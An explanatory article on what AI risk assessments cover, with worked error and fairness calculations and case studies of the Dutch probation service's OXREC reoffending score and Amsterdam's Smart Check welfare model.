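# What an AI risk assessment covers: bias checks, robustness testing, explainability audits, data provenance and compliance mapping

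## What an AI risk assessment is and what its five parts check

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of how an AI system can cause harm, how likely and how severe that harm is, and what would reduce it. Companies carry one out before they sell or buy a system, and public bodies do so before they let software influence decisions about citizens. Five checks recur in laws, standards and practice: bias checks, robustness testing, explainability audits, data provenance and compliance mapping.

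In AI risk assessment, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. This definition appears in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for organisations that build or use AI. The harm can fall on one person, a group, a company, society or the environment, and the result of an assessment depends on whose harm counts. *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that a technology company may think first of its finances and reputation. The public may think first of the people the system treats wrongly.

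Risk assessments overlap with impact assessments, audits and conformity assessments. An impact assessment covers a system's good and bad effects on people and society, whereas a risk assessment covers only harm. An audit examines a system against stated criteria and can be internal (done by the system's owner) or external (done by an outsider). The Ada Lovelace Institute reserves "algorithmic audit" for outside scrutiny, while *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts internal audits as well. In a conformity assessment, a provider (whoever develops a system and places it on the market) shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. High-risk systems are those in uses to which the Act attaches its strictest duties short of a ban.

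### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a tax office wants software that scores tax returns so that its inspectors can check the ones most likely to contain a serious error. The assessor first describes the system's purpose, its users, the data it takes in, the decision based on each score and the laws that apply. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places a first decision on whether to go ahead after this description and an initial survey of possible impacts. The tax office might decide at that point that it does not need the software.

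Staff usually identify harms in a workshop, where they work through a list of prompts. At a tax office that scores returns, they might note that honest taxpayers could face months of investigation, that one group could face more of it than another, and that inspectors could stop looking at returns with low scores. How the office ranks these harms depends on who takes part. Canada's federal government has the project team fill in a questionnaire, which in 2023 had 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a process for Britain's National Health Service that uses a panel of patients, doctors and nurses instead.

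Measurement then provides evidence for the estimates of likelihood and severity. NIST advises assessors to start with the most significant risks and to record any they cannot measure. Recording these matters because they may be large or small.

To judge the result, many organisations multiply two scores. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) has a team rate likelihood from 1 (under 5%) to 5 (over 80%), rate impact from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. If the tax office rates wrongful investigations as likely (4) and their impact as moderate (3), the risk scores 12 out of 25. The method is quick but crude, because a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a near-certain but trivial harm (5 × 1). The toolkit also gives numerical bands for impacts such as downtime, financial loss, delays and complaints, but lists equity, fairness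 and loss of privacy separately, without numbers.

To decide what to do about a score of 12, the office has to compare it with its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST doesn't prescribe a level of tolerance, so two organisations can reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

The next step is to treat the risk. The tax office can avoid it by dropping the software, limit it by having an inspector read each flagged return before any letter goes out, shift part of the liability to the vendor by contract, or accept the risk. The risk that remains after treatment is called the residual risk, and the provider should document it for the people who will use the system.

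The last step is monitoring, which is needed because tax rules, taxpayers and the software all change. Assessors often review the system on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, and also after any significant change, because it is hard to say in advance how large a change must be to matter. They return to an earlier step if a problem turns up in use, and NIST accordingly warns against treating its list of actions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

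### The five checks

A bias check compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups of people. At the tax office, the assessor would check whether the software wrongly flags, say, immigrants more often than other taxpayers. The evidence is a table of rates for each group, with the number of people used to calculate each rate. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) reports that more than 70 fairness metrics are available for such comparisons. A system with balanced figures can still be unfair. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly even across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

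Robustness testing checks whether a system's performance holds when data, conditions or inputs change, by accident or by attack. A tester might run the tax software on returns from a later year to see how well it handles distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. The tester might then alter returns deliberately to lower their scores. Both tests produce performance figures for each condition and a record of where the system fails.

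In an explainability audit, the auditor tests whether anyone can explain the system's outputs, and whether the explanations are true to the system and useful to the people who get them. Suppose a letter tells a taxpayer that high travel expenses triggered an inspection. The auditor can change the travel expenses, keep everything else the same and see whether the system's score changes. Checking whether taxpayers understand the letter requires a separate test with readers.

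Data provenance is the record of where data came from, what rights cover its use, and what was done to it. For the tax software, the assessor would find out which years' returns were used in training, who labelled returns as faulty, which records the developers threw out, and whether the law allowed the reuse. The assessor would look for this in documents such as source lists, licences and processing logs. Provenance can also explain a result from another check. For example, if inspectors in the past mostly examined the returns of small traders, the training data will hold many known errors by small traders and few by anyone else.

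Compliance mapping produces a table that lists the legal duties that apply to a system and links each to a control, a test and a piece of evidence. For a duty to give reasons, the row might contain a letter template as the control, a test of the template with readers, and the report on that test as evidence. An empty cell shows work that nobody has done. The actions suggested in NIST's *Govern* similarly include documenting which laws apply and whether anyone has reviewed the system against them.

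Unlike the other checks, data provenance and compliance mapping depend on paperwork. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM listed risks that an assessor can measure with only a finished model and its data: performance, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack and explainability. Provenance and legal compliance are not on the list because nobody can determine a licence or a legal basis from a model's outputs.

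### Where the list comes from

Several frameworks cover these five checks, though none sets out exactly these five. A prominent example is NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It divides the work into four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (context and possible harms), measure (tests) and manage (responses). It also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system works correctly and consistently, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and mishaps, and protects privacy. It treats people fairly, with harmful bias under control, and they can understand its outputs and find out how it works and who is responsible for it.

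NIST treats robustness as part of validity and reliability, and the provenance of training data as part of accountability and transparency. It places legal requirements under its govern function.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In December NIST (2026) released a draft successor called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the US administration wants to use instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the four functions and their 72 subcategories. It is open for comment until 8 February 2027.

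In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist that organisations use to assess their own systems. It is based on seven requirements from the group's 2019 ethics guidelines: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments.

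These documents have not produced one agreed procedure. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found no standard process or common vocabulary, though most methods included identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigation, monitoring and communicating the findings. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) drew on a review of 16 frameworks and knew of none that covered all eight ethical principles they used. The frameworks also relied mainly on the assessor's subjective judgement. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a system "passed a risk assessment" unless they also know the method and the criteria.

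### The basic error measures

Much of the evidence in bias checks and robustness tests is counts of errors. Suppose the tax office tries its software on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have filed a return with a serious error. The base rate, which is the share of a group that actually has the property the software predicts, is 10%. The software scores each person from 0 to 100. The office sets a threshold of 50, so the software flags everyone who scores 50 or more.

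| | Return has an error | Return is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 true positives | 90 false positives | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive here is an honest taxpayer who comes under inspection, and a false negative is a faulty return that the software misses. The false positive rate is the share of correct returns that the software flags, 90 of 900 or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of faulty returns that it misses, 30 of 100 or 30%. Precision measures how far an inspector can trust a flag. It is the share of flags that are right, 70 of 160 or 44%. Overall accuracy is less informative, because the software classifies 880 of 1,000 people correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly.

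Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | People flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 360 | 270 | 10 | 25% |
| 50 | 160 | 90 | 30 | 44% |
| 70 | 58 | 18 | 60 | 69% |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 70 cuts the number of honest people the office troubles from 270 to 18, but increases the number of errors it misses from 10 to 60. With the same software and data, no threshold reduces both, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and for whom. NIST leaves setting such thresholds to human judgement.

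The base rate matters just as much. If the office uses the same software on another 1,000 people, only 20 of whom have made an error, and both error rates at the threshold of 50 stay the same, the software will catch 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Precision falls from 44% to 12.5%.

Two further measures describe the scores themselves. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 100 faulty returns with each of the 900 correct ones gives 90,000 pairs. If the assessor sorts the scores into four bands, divided at the thresholds 30, 50 and 70, a pair counts as one success when the faulty return is in the higher band and as half a success when both returns are in the same band. The total is 78,570 successes, for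 an AUC of about 0.87.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the office reads a score of 60 as a 60% chance of an error, then about 60 in every 100 people with that score should have made one. The software fails this test because only 30 of the 102 people who score between 50 and 69, or 29%, have made an error. It ranks people well but overstates their chance of an error. This is harmful if an official treats the score as a probability, but not if inspectors just work down the list from the top.

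Calculating all these figures requires knowing the truth about all 1,000 returns. A real tax office learns it only for the returns it inspects, so it can't estimate how many false negatives there are unless it also inspects a random sample of the returns that the software passed.

### Who assesses, and with what access

The developer has the most access to the source code, training data, test results and the people who made the design decisions. It also has an interest in the outcome. Verma and colleagues write that outsiders have little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results.

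A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sees its own cases, complaints and outcomes, but the vendor may have told it nothing about how the model was built. Piorkowski and colleagues compare the deployer to a home inspector, who judges a finished house using instruments and experience. This kind of inspection can find a high error rate without finding its cause.

Paid auditors can examine what their contract gives them access to. They are more objective than the developer's own staff, but they cost more and there is some risk that trade secrets leak. Regulators may have the legal power to demand documents. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners that covers banks' testing, data governance, compliance and internal audit of AI. Under the EU AI Act, independent organisations called notified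 bodies examine the technical documentation of certain high-risk systems before those systems reach the market.

Journalists and academic researchers usually have neither an AI system's code nor a right to see it. They work from public records, outputs they can collect and the accounts of people the system has scored. These sources can be enough for a bias check. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with defendants' later criminal records, and reported racial bias in its errors.

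## All five checks on one system: the Dutch probation service's reoffending score

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and prisons on suspects and convicted people. They estimate how likely someone is to offend again and suggest conditions to lower the risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. A judge can weigh this advice when deciding on a prison sentence or an early release. From 2018 until February 2026, the officers had to use OXREC (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), which uses thirteen personal characteristics to estimate the chance of reoffending within one or two years. The probation service, which consists of three organisations, used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

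*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) is the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms. Between January and October 2025, the inspectors read source code, design documents, training material and scientific studies, and interviewed managers, privacy officers and five probation officers. They assessed OXREC on technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, human control and governance, and looked separately at the EU AI Act. They concluded that the service did not use OXREC responsibly.

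### How OXREC calculates a score

The thirteen characteristics are sex, age, length of detention, a current violent offence, an earlier violent offence, marital status, education, employment, income, neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each answer has a fixed weight. The software adds up the weights and converts the total into a percentage. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

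OXREC is a Cox proportional hazards model, a type of statistical model from the 1970s that was first used to estimate patients' chances of survival. In its standard form, the chance of reoffending is

1 − S^(e^x)

where x is the total of the weights and S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in the period. Suppose S is 0.80, so that 20% of these people reoffend. For someone who differs from them only in misusing drugs, x is 0.4117 and e^x is about 1.51. The chance is then 1 − 0.80^1.51, or 29%.

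Officers see the percentages and a risk category. For general reoffending, meaning any new offence, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10% and 30%.

### Robustness: software that did not match the model

The inspectors compared the service's code with the formulas and weights that OXREC's developers at the University of Oxford had published. They found three faults, all present since the service introduced the tool in 2018.

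The most serious fault was that the software used the formula for detained people on people who were not in detention, and vice versa. This raised the estimates for non-detained people and lowered them for detained people.

The software also counted anyone detained for less than six months as non-detained. Because the formulas were swapped, these people got the right one by accident. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula, so it makes sense that the inspectors want the service to verify the software again after every change.

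Finally, the weight for drug misuse in general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571. For someone whose risk would otherwise be 30%, the standard formula gives about 47% with the published weight and 45% with the faulty one.

Checking that software matches a published model requires no new data and little statistics. A tester invents a few people, works out their scores by hand from the publication, enters their details into the software and compares the results. Testing one person with a long detention and one with none would probably have revealed the swap. The service had too few software tests to catch it, and it went unnoticed for seven years.

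The developers had tested OXREC on 15,401 Dutch people before the service adopted it. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in the original Swedish study. The inspectors call the Dutch result "limited" and the Swedish one "reasonable". The Dutch figure describes the model without the software faults, and the service never measured how well the version its officers used predicted reoffending.

### What the 21% figure counts

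To estimate the effect of the faults, the inspectors ran a simulation, described in an annex to their report. They generated every possible combination of OXREC's inputs, more than 2.9 million in all, and calculated the chance of reoffending for each in two ways: as the developers intended, and as the service's software did it. The second calculation included the software faults and left out two of the original model's variables, migration background and severe mental illness. The inspectors then checked whether the two calculations gave different risk categories.

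| Category given by the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

All the percentages were at least slightly wrong, but most stayed in the right category. For example, a person who gets 35% instead of 37% is still classed as medium risk. For general reoffending, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2, and some errors exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average error was about one point, because the two swapped formulas differ less.

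The 21% is therefore a share of combinations, not of people, and a rare combination counts as much as one that officers see every week. The simulation is probably also skewed towards underestimates. Three of the four options for length of detention are six months or longer, and the swap lowered the scores of people in those groups. In a complete set of combinations, half would also include a severe mental illness, which the software ignored. The service's real clients include suspects and convicted people who were never in detention, and the swap raised their scores. Among real clients, the share of wrong categories could be higher or lower than 21%, and more of the errors could be overestimates.

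This distinction soon disappeared. Security Management's trade-press article *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* put the share of advice with a wrong risk estimate at about a quarter. The inspectors' own summary and the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), both give the figure as 21% of "cases". The response also attributes the whole figure to software faults and does not mention the two missing variables.

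### Data provenance: Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

OXREC's weights come from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. In 2025 the Dutch service was applying them to prisoners, to convicted people who were not in prison and to suspects who had not been convicted. The developers had already found a distribution shift when they tested OXREC on a Dutch group, which had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less.

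As a result, OXREC greatly overestimated the risk in the Netherlands. The developers multiplied everyone's prediction by the same factor so that the average matched the observed rate. This improved calibration for the group as a whole, but it could not correct the weight of any single characteristic. The AUC stayed the same because the ranking of people did not change.

Eleven of the thirteen input variables were also defined differently in the Swedish and Dutch data. The Swedish data counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counted volunteers and people caring for their children, so it applied a weight learned from paid workers to people without wages. The developers had published a table of these differences and warned that they might have contributed to the weaker results.

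The original model had fifteen variables. The service removed one of them, migration background, because the Dutch constitution forbids treating people differently on the basis of ethnicity. The software instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one.

Suppose that weight were 1. The original model would add 1 for a person with a migration background and 0 for anyone else, while the Dutch software would add 0.3075 for everybody. In a group with the Swedish mix of backgrounds, the average would be correct, but the score would be 0.69 too low for each person with a migration background and 0.31 too high for everyone else. The inspectors accept this method for testing a model on a whole population, but not for assessing one person.

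The other missing variable was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The developers had no Dutch data on it, so the software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, and officers had no way to enter one. Since severe mental illness raises the predicted risk in the original model, OXREC underestimated the risk for people with such an illness.

Removing a variable properly requires retraining the model, because the weights depend on each other. If income and employment overlap, for example, dropping income changes how much employment should count. The service could have had OXREC retrained during the Dutch test, or later with the data it had collected since 2018, but did neither.

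In the simulation, the inspectors treated the original model as correct, including the migration variable that the service had good legal reasons to leave out. A model retrained on Dutch data without that variable would be a better benchmark, but it does not exist yet.

### Explainability: a public formula that officers could not use

OXREC's formula and weights are public, and the model is simple enough for a reader to trace a score back to the answers that produced it. But probation officers did not see the weights in their software, so they could not tell whether a high-risk rating was mainly due to the person's age, drug use or neighbourhood. The service also uses three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007), and these do show officers the points for each question.

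The government had taken a more favourable view of OXREC in 2020. In *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, minister Dekker called the tool transparent and clear for probation officers. He pointed to the published research and said the tool produced a percentage, not a high or low risk category. The software that the inspectors examined in 2025 showed both. A percentage is more precise than a category, but an officer cannot tell from it why a person received that score.

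Every advice report stated the OXREC result, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found references to it in 97 published court rulings. A defence lawyer who recalculated a client's score from the published formula would have got a different number from the one in the file. The published explanation described the model accurately, but the software didn't match it, so an auditor has to test explanations on the system that people use.

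### Bias: neighbourhood and income as proxies

In 2020 a Dutch professor, Gijs van Dijck, warned that OXREC's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The software derived the score from a person's postcode and socio-economic data from Statistics Netherlands. Because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, the score can act as a proxy for ethnicity even though nobody enters a person's ethnicity.

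The service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity. Dekker told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race, ethnicity, religion or descent. Both replies deal with direct discrimination, but Van Dijck had warned about indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage. Neither the service nor the minister gave evidence that the score was not a proxy for ethnicity.

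The inspectors applied a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which lists both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such variables only if it shows that they substantially improve the system, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm, and if it keeps monitoring quality. The service had not met these conditions, so the inspectors considered its use of OXREC prohibited.

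The service defended the neighbourhood score by writing that it changed the estimated chance of reoffending by only 0–2% on average. That defence weakened its case, because if the figure is right, the score can hardly have improved the estimates substantially. Dekker, however, had said that the score made them more reliable. Testing the model on Dutch data with and without the two variables would settle this, but the service had not made that comparison.

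In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen, agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic. The probation service will remove a variable only if it finds that using it to distinguish between people is unjustified.

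The inspectors found two suspect inputs but did not compare OXREC's errors for people with and without a migration background, so nobody knows how much the tool disadvantaged either group in practice. To find out, the service would have to choose a measure of fairness and would need data on migration background, which OXREC does not record.

### Compliance: a missing assessment and a dispute about the AI Act

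The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment for profiling of this kind. Such an assessment covers the risks to people's privacy and the measures that would reduce them. The service had carried out one for its advisory work as a whole, but it did not mention algorithms or their risks. A compliance map could have marked the duty as fulfilled because the document existed, so a reviewer has to read the evidence as well as check that it exists.

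The service had also taken no steps to comply with the EU AI Act, because it believed that OXREC was not AI. It argued that OXREC does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors replied that, under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. It must, however, be able to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. In their view OXREC does this, because a computer derived its weights from records of prisoners who had or had not reoffended. They therefore classed it as high-risk, with most of the duties applying from August 2030.

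Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), agree with the inspectors about learning during use but are less sure about inference. In a classical statistical model such as OXREC, people decide beforehand which variables to include and how they relate, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can find patterns that nobody specified, such as a separate risk group of young suspects with many convictions. If inference requires finding patterns in this way, OXREC is not an AI system.

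But statistics and machine learning are hard to separate. Bijlsma and his co-authors point out that naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, also just estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists usually call it machine learning. A model's purpose may be a better guide, and OXREC's purpose, predicting what individuals will do, fits the Act's definition. The European Commission's guidelines also support a broad reading, although they are not binding.

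Bijlsma and colleagues also question the inspectors' view that the three tools for sexual offences are not AI. The inspectors exempted these tools because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues argue that the exemption seems meant for simple software that sorts or filters records, whereas the tools also rest on statistical research.

A broad reading could extend the Act to ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect a person's liberty, even though the Act lists predicting reoffending as a high-risk use. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. Until then, an organisation in the service's position would do well to record its reasoning and plan for both outcomes. The GDPR and the ban on discrimination apply to OXREC either way.

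### Human control

The inspectors' last two themes, human control and governance, fall outside the five checks. Human control concerns whether a person can and does overrule the system. It also matters legally because the AI Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling. The inspectors thought the ban did not apply to OXREC because an officer made the final estimate.

The service combined officers' judgement with a score because it wanted to limit the influence of gut feeling and because officers rarely learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend. In its training material, the service told officers that OXREC supported their judgement but did not replace it, and that they could depart from the score if they gave reasons.

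Other parts of the training pushed officers to rely on the score. An internal podcast compared the reliability of an officer's own judgement to a coin toss. OXREC's AUC of 0.68 is closer to a coin toss (0.5) than to perfect prediction (1). For a case in which OXREC gives a low risk and the officer thinks it is medium, the podcast suggested checking whether the score was one or two percentage points from the medium category and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the software's average error for general reoffending was larger than that margin.

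The software's design also encouraged officers to agree with the OXREC result, because it showed them the result immediately before asking for their final judgement. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring bias, in which a number people have just seen influences their own estimate, and of automation bias, in which people trust a computer's output too much.

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgement matched the OXREC category in 78% of cases. This figure doesn't show how often officers would have reached the same conclusion without the score. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that OXREC counted as much as their own estimate and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusion in full. An earlier study by VU Amsterdam found that OXREC and criminal history had the most influence on officers' judgements of general reoffending,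 but that OXREC was not decisive. For violent reoffending, OXREC was the most influential factor. The service could better measure the score's influence by having officers record an estimate before they see the score and then counting how often they change it.

Category names can mislead officers too. In OXREC, a high risk of general reoffending means a chance above 50%, while in STATIC-99R "high" starts at 19.6%, and the officer sees no percentage. An officer who uses both tools could easily assume that "high" means the same chance in each.

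### Governance

Governance covers who is responsible for a system and what they must do to keep it working. In the probation service, no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, staff gave advice on them case by case, and the directors made the decisions.

Many of the other problems persisted because of this. The service had no schedule for retesting OXREC, no standard procedure to check for discrimination and too little legal knowledge of the AI Act. It did not act on Van Dijck's warning for five years. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid recommended clear responsibilities, regular validation and retraining, verification of the software, compliance with the law and a progress report every six months.

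The Netherlands Court of Audit had already reported in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that six of the nine failed to meet basic requirements. OXREC was not among the nine. The audit framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights, with ethics as a part of each. Auditors can use such a broad framework to compare very different agencies, but finding the swapped formulas required comparing the code with the publication line by line.

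### The pause and what has happened since

The inspectors told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025. They later wrote that the logical course was to repair the faults as soon as possible or suspend OXREC. The service warned, however, that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. It corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025 and paused OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out.

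Parliament asked why the pause had taken so long. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Van Bruggen answered that the change affected many officers and that the service first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. Officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, but now without the score and with safeguards such as a review by a colleague.

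The pause is meant to be temporary. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the service will verify all of the software before using OXREC again. It has commissioned a data protection impact assessment and is investigating whether the tool discriminates. The government still expects OXREC to make advice more consistent and efficient.

The effect on past cases is unknown. Van Bruggen told parliament that it is impossible to know whether officers would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct their judgement. She also said she knew of no case in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavy punishment. That is weak evidence that the scores did no harm if nobody can trace a score's effect on a sentence. But the service could recalculate the scores wherever it has kept the answers, which would show how many people it had placed in the wrong category.

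The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (1848.nl, 2026), a government letter of 22 September, is about national reoffending figures for 2012–2022, including those for people who had completed community service or probation supervision. Such figures could help recalibrate OXREC for the Dutch population, but the developers would need data on individuals to retrain it.

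## Bias checks: Amsterdam's welfare application model

Smart Check was a model that flagged welfare applications in Amsterdam for investigation. The city government checked several times whether its errors differed between groups of people, a comparison that the inspectors who examined OXREC did not make. The city found bias in the first version, corrected it and tried the corrected version on new applicants in the summer of 2023. That version was biased in the opposite direction, and the city dropped the model.

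### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home. Payments can be late in the meantime. In more than half of these investigations the city finds no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

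The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial review of welfare applications. It wanted to open fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and reduce the bias its own staff showed. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, a second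 investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. That term includes honest mistakes in applications as well as fraud.

### Four measures of the same errors

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, asked the city for the model and its documentation in 2023 and received both. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

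This arrangement let outsiders study the system without seeing its data, but they had to trust the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the totals showed no sign of manipulation and broadly agreed with the city's internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Small differences between groups therefore deserve little weight.

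The published figures for the original, uncorrected model give four measures of group fairness:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

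Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, 177 of them wrongly. The false discovery rate divides those 177 by the 530 flagged applicants, the false positive share divides them by all 1,000 applicants, and the false positive rate divides them by the roughly 403 who had done nothing that called for an investigation.

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures. It flagged more of them, it wrongly flagged more of them, and a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch one. By the false discovery rate, however, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because it was wrong more often when it flagged them. The city would therefore have been investigating them on weaker grounds.

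### Why the measures disagree

We can use the table to calculate each group's base rate, the share of its applicants that the city labelled as worth investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of a group that needed no investigation. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%.

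| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Missed | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly passed | 226 | 393 |

Lighthouse Reports does not say whether these figures come from the training and test data, a later set of applications or the pilot, though it had totals for all of them. The high base rates suggest that the figures come from the training and test data, in which more than half of the cases were positive. But the 29% gap in the false positive share is close to the 30% that the city found on the later applications.

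The base rate connects the measures. Take a group with base rate p. The model catches a fraction of the investigation-worthy cases, called the true positive rate (TPR), so its correct flags make up p × TPR of the group. For each correct flag there are FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) wrong ones, where FDR is the false discovery rate. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who needed no investigation, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

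FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

For non-Dutch applicants the three factors are 1.48, 0.50 and 0.59, which multiply to 0.44. For Dutch applicants they are 0.89, 0.66 and 0.44, which multiply to 0.26. The first factor differs most between the groups. If the model had caught the same fraction of cases in both groups and its flags had been equally reliable, the false positive rate would still have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants.

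Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which dealt with the dispute over COMPAS. It leads to the impossibility result. If two groups have different base rates and the model makes some false positives and catches some true cases, then the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. A perfect model is an exception because it has no false positives. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) extends the result by showing that an imperfect but informative model with equal error rates in both groups must flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

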